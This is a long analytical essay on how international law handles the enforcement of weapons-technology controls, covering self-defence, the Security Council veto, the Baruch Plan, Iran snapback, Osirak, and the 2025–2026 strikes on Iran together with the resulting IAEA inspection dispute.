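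### Self-defence and the dispute over imminence

Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately but does not need its permission. This makes self-defence an attractive justification for governments that expect to lose a Council vote.

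Some lawyers think the wording rules out striking first. Those who accept a first strike usually rely on a standard that arose from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Buchanan and Keohane note that the modern idea of an imminent attack is somewhat vague, and usually covers both missiles in flight and armies that have mobilised with apparently aggressive intent.

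A secret weapons plant fits this standard badly. It may be years from producing anything, and once a weapon is ready it may be too late to find it. So some governments and scholars would ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm, rather than how soon the harm will come. *Grasping neither war nor peace* (Banta, 2018) describes a similar argument by Buchanan. If a state may defend itself against an immediate attack, Buchanan sees no reason in principle why it may never act against a later one, as long as the evidence of unjust harm is good enough.

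Evidence that an attack is coming is usually weaker the further off the attack is. Anyone can see tanks crossing a border, but to predict an attack five years ahead, a government has to guess at its rival's technical progress, its intentions and everything that might change them. A frightened government will also often believe that its last chance to act has come. Requiring that an attack be imminent is a crude rule, but outsiders can check whether a government has followed it.

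Article 51 is little use to an enforcement force. The right of self-defence belongs to states under attack and to states that come to their aid, and breaking a technology control is not in itself an armed attack. A force that wants to act early and lawfully against an unwilling state outside the treaty needs authorization from the Security Council.

### How one vote stops the Council

A substantive decision of the Security Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member accused of a violation could veto enforcement against itself. It could also block any reform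 of these rules, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members.

In practice the veto also protects the permanent members' friends. When the IAEA reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. After the second referral in September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged further action unlikely because Russia and China had opposed the referral. The Council had the same powers in both years, but relations among its permanent members were far worse in 2026.

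There is a serious case for the veto. The political scientist Inis Claude, whom Buchanan and Keohane quote, compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". He thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when great powers are in sharp conflict. A UN force sent against the wishes of a nuclear-armed state could start the war that the technology control was meant to prevent. However, this argument covers only measures that a great power might fight over, so it does not seem to justify a permanent member's veto of a team of experts who write reports.

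Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has met to debate every veto, which puts some pressure on the state that cast it to explain itself in public, though it faces no penalty for a poor explanation. Under a 1950 resolution, the Assembly may also recommend collective measures, including force, when a veto has stopped the Security Council from acting. But these recommendations are not binding, and it is doubtful that one could make it lawful to attack a state without its consent.

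### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to remove the veto from technology control in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In January, the General Assembly created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. In March, an American committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, mainly the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The report recommended international ownership of the dangerous parts of the atomic industry but did not address punishment for violations. Bernard Baruch, a financier and longtime presidential adviser, added punishments and presented the plan to the commission on 14 June.

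*The Baruch Plan* (1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, because it would have to know at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. It would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world.

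International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could run plants that make bomb material, any other such plant would be illegal, whatever its owner intended. The IAEA lacks this advantage because an NPT member may lawfully enrich uranium under safeguards.

Baruch listed five offences that deserved fixed, swift and certain penalties: possessing or using an atomic bomb, possessing or separating material suitable for one, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He suggested that individuals might be punished on the principles of the Nuremberg trials, then under way. He also insisted, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

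His reason was time, since he estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Twelve months is long enough for the Council to debate the matter, but one permanent member could have used its veto to block any decision.

The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge, but only in stages and after the control system was working. In the meantime it would keep its monopoly while other countries opened their mines and laboratories. On 19 June the Soviet Union proposed disarming first, under a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months.

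Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, stresses that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority. The worry about being outvoted was reasonable. When the commission adopted its report on 30 December, ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

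Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the debate over the Baruch Plan for the *New York Herald Tribune*. Gromyko said the plan undermined the unanimity of the great powers and contradicted the Charter, but he called it "indisputable" that the inspection bodies should work by their own rules and take some decisions by majority vote. By the end of 1946 the Soviet Union had therefore accepted, at least in words, that it could not veto inspections, though it still rejected letting other governments vote to punish it.

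The punishment clause probably gained the United States less than Baruch thought. Punishing a great power would have meant war, however the vote went. The commission also noted in its report that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which no veto can remove. Delegates had privately called the clause "unrealistic" in June, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's work. The commission stopped meeting in 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August. Giving up the punishment clause might not have saved the plan. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think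 an agreement was possible or even desirable. The clause did give them an easy and principled reason to refuse.

### Reversing the veto: snapback

In 2015 the permanent members agreed to limit their vetoes in one case. Iran had agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on.

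Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted (UN News, 2025). It had thirty days to adopt a resolution doing so, which needed nine votes and no veto. The United States, Britain or France could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this. Diplomats called the procedure "snapback". The Council had planned something similar for Iraq in 1999 but never used it.

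The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback anyway in 2020. Nearly all the other Council members held that it was no longer a participant and ignored the attempt. On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, sent their own notification. When the Council voted on 19 September, four members supported continued sanctions relief, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. With only four votes in favour, the resolution would have failed even without a veto, which gives the result more legitimacy than the rules required.

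A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months to allow time for diplomacy, and lost by the same margin. The sanctions came back on 27 September. Russia's representative had told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

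Russia and China have several arguments:

- The Europeans skipped a step. The deal set up a dispute procedure of up to 35 days, and CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported the argument that a state could trigger snapback only after that procedure had failed.
- The Europeans had broken the deal themselves, by imposing sanctions of their own on Iran. The Russian Mission to the UN invoked the "clean hands" doctrine, by which a party that violates an agreement loses the right to use its remedies.
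- The United States caused the crisis by walking out, which led Iran to scale back its compliance.
- Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Since they think snapback never happened, Russia and China hold that all the sanctions ended for good on that day.

Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification by a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The wording supports this, and it does not require the notifying state to have met its own obligations. The objection about the skipped step is more serious, because the deal required the complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure. The Europeans had invoked that procedure in January 2020 and said they had exhausted it. A court could have decided whether an attempt more than five years old was enough, but the drafters had not given any court that role.

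The *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, describes how this gap has hampered the committee that is supposed to supervise the sanctions. The committee works by consensus, but Russia and China deny that it exists, so it has had no regular chair. In April 2026 they blocked updates to the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the committee's expert panel. In March they had held up the Council's whole monthly programme to try to prevent a briefing on the committee's work. The briefing took place only because the Council settles its agenda by procedural vote, which Russia and China lost by 11 to 2.

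Snapback removed the veto over restoring sanctions but left Russia and China able to obstruct nearly every later step needed to apply them. The sanctions still have some effect because governments that accept them can enforce them at home. Anyone who copies snapback should make sanctions automatic in their administration as well as their return, by letting the Secretary-General appoint the monitors and guaranteeing the monitors' budget for as long as the measures last. An independent panel should also decide within the thirty days whether the notification was valid.

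Snapback is also a poor model for authorising force because a raid, unlike sanctions, cannot be reversed. Russia and China gave up a veto that protected Iran, for ten years and under a deal they had helped to write. Baruch had asked the Soviet Union to agree to be punished itself, which Russia and China did not do.

### Vetoing the monitors

The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. The panel had been investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April, while the sanctions remained in force.

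On 17 September 2026, Russia and China similarly vetoed an American proposal to extend the Iran panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members had voted for it, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reported that the American ambassador later told the General Assembly that Russia had sent fighter aircraft to Iran in late 2025. If he was right, the veto kept the panel from investigating Russia's own conduct.

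| Arrangement | If the Council cannot agree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| New sanctions or force under Chapter VII | Nothing happens | The accused |
| Experts with a one-year mandate | Monitoring stops | The accused |
| Sanctions without an expiry date | They continue | The accuser |
| Snapback | Old sanctions return | The accuser |

Drafters therefore have to decide what should happen if the Council never agrees again. Sanctions that last until the Council lifts them can outlive their purpose, as they did in Iraq. But if the monitors' mandate expires unless renewed, it can end before the measures they monitor, which makes little sense.

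After the North Korea panel closed, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. The United States wants a similar body for Iran. Such a team can collect good evidence, but its members are all on one side of the dispute, and it has no UN mandate to ask other governments for information. It would be more credible if it invited neutral experts, published its sources where it safely could, and investigated violations by its members' friends as well.

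### Five tests for using force

None of these voting rules tells the Council when it ought to use force. In 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq, a UN High-level Panel of sixteen former officials and diplomats proposed five tests in its report *A More Secure World*:

- Seriousness of threat: is the threatened harm clear and serious enough to justify military force?
- Proper purpose: is the main aim to stop that threat, whatever other motives may be present?
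- Last resort: has the Council explored every non-military option, with reasonable grounds for thinking that none would work?
- Proportional means: are the scale, duration and intensity of the action the minimum needed?
- Balance of consequences: does the action have a reasonable chance of success, and is it unlikely to leave things worse than inaction would?

Suppose the Council is considering a raid on a factory that is making nerve agent. The threat easily meets the seriousness test. But if the owner will let inspectors seal the building tonight, force is not the last resort. If engineers can disable the plant by removing one reaction vessel, bombing it is not proportionate. And if an explosion would spread the agent over a nearby town, the raid may fail the fifth test even if it passes the other four.

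The Panel accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack. It wanted governments that feared a more distant threat to bring their evidence to the Council, which could authorise preventive force. If the Council refused, the Panel reasoned, there would by definition be time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to consider force again later. This reasoning is usually right, but it overlooks the case of a programme that is still years from producing a weapon but about to move out of reach. The Panel thought that letting each state judge this for itself was more dangerous still, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all."

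World leaders did not adopt the tests at their 2005 summit. Adopting them would still have been useful, because governments would have had to give reasons that others could examine. It would not have prevented a cynical veto or punished a government that lied about its evidence.

### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive force

Buchanan and Keohane wanted to punish such lies. They argued in 2004 that states could be trusted with preventive force only if they had to answer for it afterwards. Their scheme allows preventive force only against threats of sudden and massive violations of human rights. It is based on the interests of everyone affected, including people in the target country, rather than on the security of the state that feels threatened.

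A government that wanted to use force would first sign a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting the scheme's conditions. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council, where opponents would also have to argue their case. Both sides would know their statements were being recorded. Buchanan and Keohane observe that governments in the World Trade Organization already avoid legal arguments that others could later turn against them, and they expect similar caution here.

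If the Council approved and the attack went ahead, an impartial commission would then enter the country. It would compare what it found with what each side had told the Council, and judge whether the attackers had used proportionate force. Article 51 requires much less. Under it, the state that used force reports on itself, with no criteria for the report and no consequences for a bad one.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, if the attack turned out to be unjustified, the attackers would owe compensation and would lose much of their say in running any territory they had occupied. If it turned out to be justified, the states that had opposed it might have to help pay for reconstruction or supply peacekeepers. Buchanan and Keohane compare these states to conscientious objectors, who may refuse to fight but must accept equivalent burdens.

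If the Council blocked the proposal, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which would hold its own hearing before any attack and its own review afterwards. This is the most controversial part of the scheme, because it would let a group of states approve an attack that the Council had rejected.

### Who would judge, and who would collect?

An attacker with a permanent seat could veto the commission's report. To prevent this, Buchanan and Keohane adapt an idea of the lawyer Thomas Franck. The Council would agree in advance to treat all votes on the commission's members, its report and any penalties as procedural, so that nine votes would be enough. This could work, since Russia and China could not stop the procedural vote on the Council's agenda in March 2026. But the agreement has to be in the original authorisation, because after the attack a permanent member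 could veto the decision to call the question procedural.

Even an impartial commission could find out only whether a weapons plant existed and whether the attackers had described their evidence honestly, not what the target would have done if nobody had attacked. Penalising states that voted against using force is therefore risky. A government might have believed, correctly, that the weapons existed but that deterrence would work, and no inspection of the ruins could prove it wrong. Penalties should apply to false statements by either side, but not to honest predictions.

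Collecting the money is harder. Richard Tuck and Nicholas Rengger, two critics whom Banta discusses, think that a scheme able to bind powerful states would have to be something close to a world sovereign. Buchanan and Keohane propose making attackers deposit assets before they act. They cite the 1981 settlement of the American hostage crisis, when Iran funded an account that a tribunal in The Hague could use to pay successful American claims. But the United States had already frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, so Iran had a strong reason to agree. The precedent is weaker for powerful states, because no one is both able and willing to withhold American or Chinese assets on that scale.

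The size of the deposit matters as much as its existence. In the earlier example, where a strike prevented 20 units of harm at a guilty site or caused 180 at an innocent one, guilt had to be more than 90% likely for a strike to reduce expected harm. An attacking government calculates differently because most of the harm falls on foreigners. If it bears only 5 of the 180 units, it gains from striking whenever guilt is more than 20% likely (5 divided by the sum of 5 and 20).

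| What the attacker expects to lose if the site is innocent | Guilt must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 5 units, with no deposit | 20% |
| 40 units, with a deposit of 175 and a one-in-five chance of losing it | 67% |
| 180 units, with a deposit of 175 that it is certain to lose | 90% |

A deposit equal to the harm that others would suffer gives the attacker the right incentive, but only if the attacker expects to lose the money. A government with an additional motive, such as winning an election or gaining control of an oilfield, would need to deposit more. The money should compensate the victims whenever the site turns out to be innocent, even if the mistake was honest. Further penalties should apply only if the attacker acted in bad faith.

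Buchanan and Keohane's best argument for why a powerful state would seek approval and accept a review is that approval saves money. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 war against Iraq, which the Security Council had authorised. In the first months of the 2003 war, which the Council had not authorised, the United States was paying more than 80% itself. A state has some reason to accept a review if it needs allies, bases and money, but much less if it can destroy the target cheaply on its own.

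### Would it license more wars?

Steven Lee objected in *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) that preventive force targets a state for aggression it has not yet committed. Buchanan and Keohane's answer draws on criminal law, which can punish conspirators before they carry out their plan. This answer is stronger for a technology control than for preventive war in general, because a treaty member that builds a forbidden weapon has already violated the treaty, whatever it intends to do with the weapon. But that violation would not by itself justify killing the people who work where the weapon is built.

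The philosopher David Luban feared that any general rule permitting preventive war against distant threats would produce too many wars. Buchanan replied that this was speculation, and that it gave reasons for caution rather than a ban. The philosopher Henry Shue criticized the scheme but thought its review might ease the mutual fear of surprise attack.

Luban's argument seems stronger, at least on the democratic coalition. Governments determined to attack can ignore the scheme, as they ignore the Council now. Hesitant governments would gain a new and respectable way to go ahead, before judges more likely to be their allies. Russia or China could also set up a coalition of their own on the same principle. The hearing and review before the Security Council do not carry this risk, because they add conditions to attacks that the Council can already authorise.

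Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical of a democratic coalition. They expected Russia and China to treat it as a hostile alliance, and feared that the dispute would damage cooperation on other matters. They came to prefer agreements in which a democracy invites named states in advance to protect it from violent overthrow, and which the Council could cancel by a procedural vote. Members of a technology treaty could similarly consent in advance to enforcement on their own territory, with nine Council members able to call off an operation and no permanent member able to veto that decision. Action against states outside the treaty would still be left to the Council.

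Banta raises a problem that better evidence would not solve. He thinks the occupation of Iraq would have gone badly even if the 2003 invasion had met all of Buchanan and Keohane's conditions, with confirmed weapons, democratic allies and an impartial review to follow. By a common rule of thumb, keeping order would have taken about 500,000 troops, and the United States never had 200,000 there. A plan to send that many would have looked like conquest and turned Iraqis against it. Most of the war's deaths came after the government fell, and reviewers who began by checking whether the weapons existed would have approved a disastrous war.

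His argument applies mainly to wars that overthrow a government. A force can close one laboratory without occupying the country, and its mandate can forbid it to stay. But the target may respond to a raid as it would to an invasion. Whoever authorises the raid should therefore have to estimate the cost of retaliation and repair beforehand, include it in the test of consequences, and set the deposit high enough to cover it.

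## When states strike without authorisation: Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 and 2026

Governments sometimes attack a suspected weapons programme without Security Council authorisation because they expect to lose the vote. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants in 2025 and 2026. The attackers said they were keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, which is also the aim of the NPT and of IAEA safeguards. But an attack can make a government want nuclear weapons more, and it can drive out the inspectors who would notice it building them.

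### Israel's attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French contractors were finishing for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors had found no violation at the site. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, claimed self-defence. He said Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that Israel had to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it once it was running would spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

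Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. It held that Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel paid no compensation and kept inspectors out of Dimona, the centre of its nuclear programme. Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability requires a penalty as well as a judgment against a standard, so the Council's response did not meet it.

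The IAEA's General Conference went a little further, cutting off technical assistance to Israel in 1981 and rejecting its delegates' credentials in 1982. The United States walked out in response and withheld its contributions until the following year. According to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Iran's mission in Vienna cited declassified American documents in June 2026 as evidence that the United States had threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension.

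*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi scientists and documents that became accessible after 2003, and finds that the raid had mixed effects. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no dedicated weapons programme. Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been working there. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium instead. Enrichment was slower and harder for Iraq, but it needed no French reactor and took place out of the inspectors' sight. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

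Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb, since nobody can know how fast Iraq would have moved with the reactor intact. But the secret programme's inefficiency also caused much of the delay, and the 1991 war and UN inspections ended the programme.

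A rough calculation shows how a successful raid can make the world less safe. A state can get a bomb before anyone can stop it only if its rulers decide to build one, are able to, and escape detection until it is too late. The risk is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions.

| | Decides to build | Is able to | Escapes detection | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a strike | 10% | 80% | 20% | 1.6% |
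| After a strike | 20% | 40% | 60% | 4.8% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the strike halves the state's ability to build a bomb but makes its rulers twice as likely to want one and three times as likely to escape detection, so the risk triples. Halving ability reduces the risk only if the product of the other two probabilities stays below twice its original value. Attackers can keep bombing to hold ability down, but that commits them to a long war.

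### The finding of 12 June 2025

The recent case against Iran began when IAEA inspectors found particles of processed uranium in samples they took in 2019 and 2020 at places Iran had never declared. Iran could not credibly explain the particles. The agency concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it to an unknown place.

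On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these sites was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In the same text, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the board also noted that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two members did not vote.

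The IAEA Board was judging Iran's lack of cooperation over past activities. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the IAEA had found no credible indications of a current, undeclared weapons programme.

The Board made its finding on 12 June 2025, the day before the first bombs fell. Its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), recalls that finding and regrets that Iran had not remedied the violation. The Arms Control Association instead dates the finding to June 2026 and presents it as a result of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The date matters to the argument over blame because neither the attacks nor Iran's later refusal of access can have caused the finding.

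### From the strikes to the Security Council

Iran responded to the finding by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its plant at Fordow. On the same day, it declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA, whose inspectors had never seen it. They planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. On 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire ended the twelve-day war soon afterwards.

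In early July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law made renewed cooperation depend on respect for Iran's sovereignty, security for its nuclear sites and scientists, and recognition of a right to enrich uranium. *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, points out that nobody knew who was supposed to give Iran these assurances. Iranian officials described the law more mildly, as a transfer of control to the Supreme National Security Council, which would consider the agency's requests one by one. The inspectors had stayed in a UN compound in Tehran during the bombing. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, says Iran expelled them on 4 July, while Rauf says the agency withdrew them.

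On 9 September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps for resuming inspections. Iran promised to declare the condition of the bombed plants and the nuclear material in them, but the agreement set no deadline. UN sanctions returned through snapback later that month. By November Iran had declared the agreement void but had not formally notified the IAEA, which reported that Iran had done nothing to carry it out. On 20 November the IAEA Board demanded full cooperation and information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran formally ended the agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

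In November 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. In February 2026 he attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva. Eleven days later, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Their first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and they later hit nuclear facilities. Grossi confirmed in March that inspectors had kept their access to undamaged sites until this war began.

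The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran because of the fighting. It resumed them in early June 2026 with a visit to the Bushehr power reactor, the only facility it has inspected since the war began. Nobody from the agency has entered the bombed sites. The Director General's statements show that inspectors have visited Iran more than once since June 2025, although JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reported only one visit.

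| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025: finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Announced a new enrichment site |
| 20 November 2025: demands cooperation and information | 19 | 3 | 12 | Ended the Cairo agreement |
| 10 June 2026: regrets the lack of any remedy | 21 | 3 | 10 | Allowed no inspections until September |
| 9 September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Offered inspections only within a wider deal |

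Support for the resolutions rose from 19 to 23 votes, but this may not mean that any country changed its position, because about a third of the Board's members change every year. Russia and China voted against every resolution. In September 2026 Niger also voted against, and another member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

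Iran's responses to these resolutions suggest that censure did not help the inspectors much. After an earlier resolution in November 2024, Iran said it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%. Waiting did not help either. Board members the UK, the United States, France and Germany listed five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 at which the Board put off its report to give Iran more time, but by September Iran had provided no new cooperation.

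In his report of 13 November 2026, Grossi said that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. He urged Iran to consider "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, the Hürriyet Daily News reported. On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks.

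### What the strikes destroyed and what they hid

The damage to Iran's nuclear industry was severe. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA had verified that more than 20,000 centrifuges were installed at three enrichment plants. Satellite pictures show that the strikes damaged all three plants and a centrifuge factory, and destroyed plants that prepared uranium for enrichment. Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped. In October 2026 Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The attackers deserve credit for this, because years of inspections and resolutions had not persuaded Iran to stop making highly enriched uranium.

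Nobody can show that the strikes disposed of the uranium Iran had already enriched. The agency estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, 184.1 kilograms enriched to 20% and several tonnes enriched to lower levels. It has not been able to verify any of this uranium since.

The IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. At 60% enrichment, 440.9 kilograms of uranium contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs. Most of the enrichment work is also done. Reaching 90%, the usual weapons grade, takes about 190 units of enrichment work per kilogram of product from natural uranium, but only about two from 60%. A small hidden plant could therefore finish the enrichment, and some of Iran's centrifuges probably survived.

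The stockpile would also be easy to hide. Rauf calculates that it fits into sixteen or more cylinders, each about a metre long and twelve centimetres wide. Grossi has said much of it is probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. Diplomats think the uninspected enrichment plant may be there too. But the agency does not know where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

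Before the strikes, inspectors were in Iranian plants almost every day. Their seals, cameras and measurements gave them "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record showing that the material in a cylinder today is the material they measured last month. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that the agency had lost this continuity for the material at the bombed sites. Even with access, inspectors would have to find and measure everything again among rubble, unexploded bombs and leaked chemicals to restore it. Some uranium may have scattered or become impossible to recover, so even an honest Iranian declaration could leave gaps that look like theft. UNSCOM had the same problem in Iraq with weapons that the government said it had destroyed in secret.

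Iran had already limited inspectors' access before the strikes, and in 2021 it stopped giving them early design information about new nuclear facilities. The strikes then interrupted inspectors' record of the bombed sites, and the gap remains because Iran has refused to report on those sites or admit anyone to them. Both sides have therefore contributed to the loss of knowledge, which makes it harder for either to prove what remains.

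### The legal arguments

The Security Council authorised none of these attacks, and Iran did not consent to them, so the attackers needed to show that they had acted in self-defence. Israel said that Iran was close to a weapon and that time to stop it was running out. The United States told the Security Council in late June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium.

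Some supporters of the strikes argue instead that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not have to show that a new attack was imminent. Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and armed groups that it supports had attacked Israel for years. The argument has some force, but the last direct exchange of fire had ended months before June 2025. If old hostilities preserved the right of self-defence indefinitely, most pairs of hostile states would always have an excuse to attack each other.

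The case against the strikes is simpler, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and the IAEA had found no credible indications of a current programme to build one. The finding of non-compliance allowed the IAEA Board to go to the Security Council, but did not entitle any member state to use force. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic argued soon after the first strikes that Israel's use of force was almost certainly illegal, since no Iranian attack was imminent even if "imminent" is read generously. The Arms Control Association also calls the June 2025 strikes illegal.

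Resolution 487 supports this view, because in 1981 the Council condemned an attack on a safeguarded reactor in a member of the NPT. Israel and the United States can point out that inspectors had reported no violation by Iraq, while the Board had just found Iran in breach and the agency could not account for some of Iran's past nuclear material. That gave them more reason to suspect Iran, but suspicion of a breach is not one of the Charter's grounds for war.

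The 2026 attack is even harder to justify as a last resort, because talks had taken place eleven days earlier and the main enrichment plants were already in ruins. The attackers could argue that they no longer knew where the uranium was, but their own earlier strike had helped cause that uncertainty. If states could rely on uncertainty resulting from their own unlawful strikes, each strike would help justify another.

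A separate set of rules protects some nuclear sites during wars, whoever started them. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, but it does not mention enrichment plants, and Iran, Israel and the United States have not ratified it. RUSI suggests special legal protection for all facilities under safeguards, which would reward states for accepting inspection. RUSI concedes that this would rule out force even when a state was about to produce a weapon. A new treaty could reduce that problem by ending protection for any site whose operator refused to admit inspectors. It would then need a rule for cases where a government made inspection impossible by bombing the road to the site.

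### Who is keeping the inspectors out?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that Iran's obligations apply in war as well as in peace. In a September 2026 statement, they described the Board's report to the Security Council as "necessary to send the message that safeguards obligations are not optional". They say that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, and that the Board had its own duty to report a violation once it had found one. In a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union also called the report a procedural step that the IAEA Statute requires.

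Iran replies that the attackers are blaming it for the effects of their own attack. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, wrote that "they attack Iran's safeguarded nuclear facilities, disrupt the normal process of verification" and then use the disruption as a pretext (Capital FM, *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*). The foreign ministry went further, denying any non-compliance and saying that the attacks had caused the supposed violations (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

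The denial fails for the undeclared sites, because Iran had refused for six years before the strikes to explain the uranium there. It is more persuasive about the loss of access, which the Board added to its complaints after the strikes. By combining the two complaints in its later resolutions, the Board made it easier for Iran to answer only the weaker one.

Russia, China and Iran jointly said that the decision to report Iran "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. Their legal objection is weak, because the Statute requires a report once the Board has found non-compliance. Their concern about politicisation is more reasonable, given the Board's five postponements.

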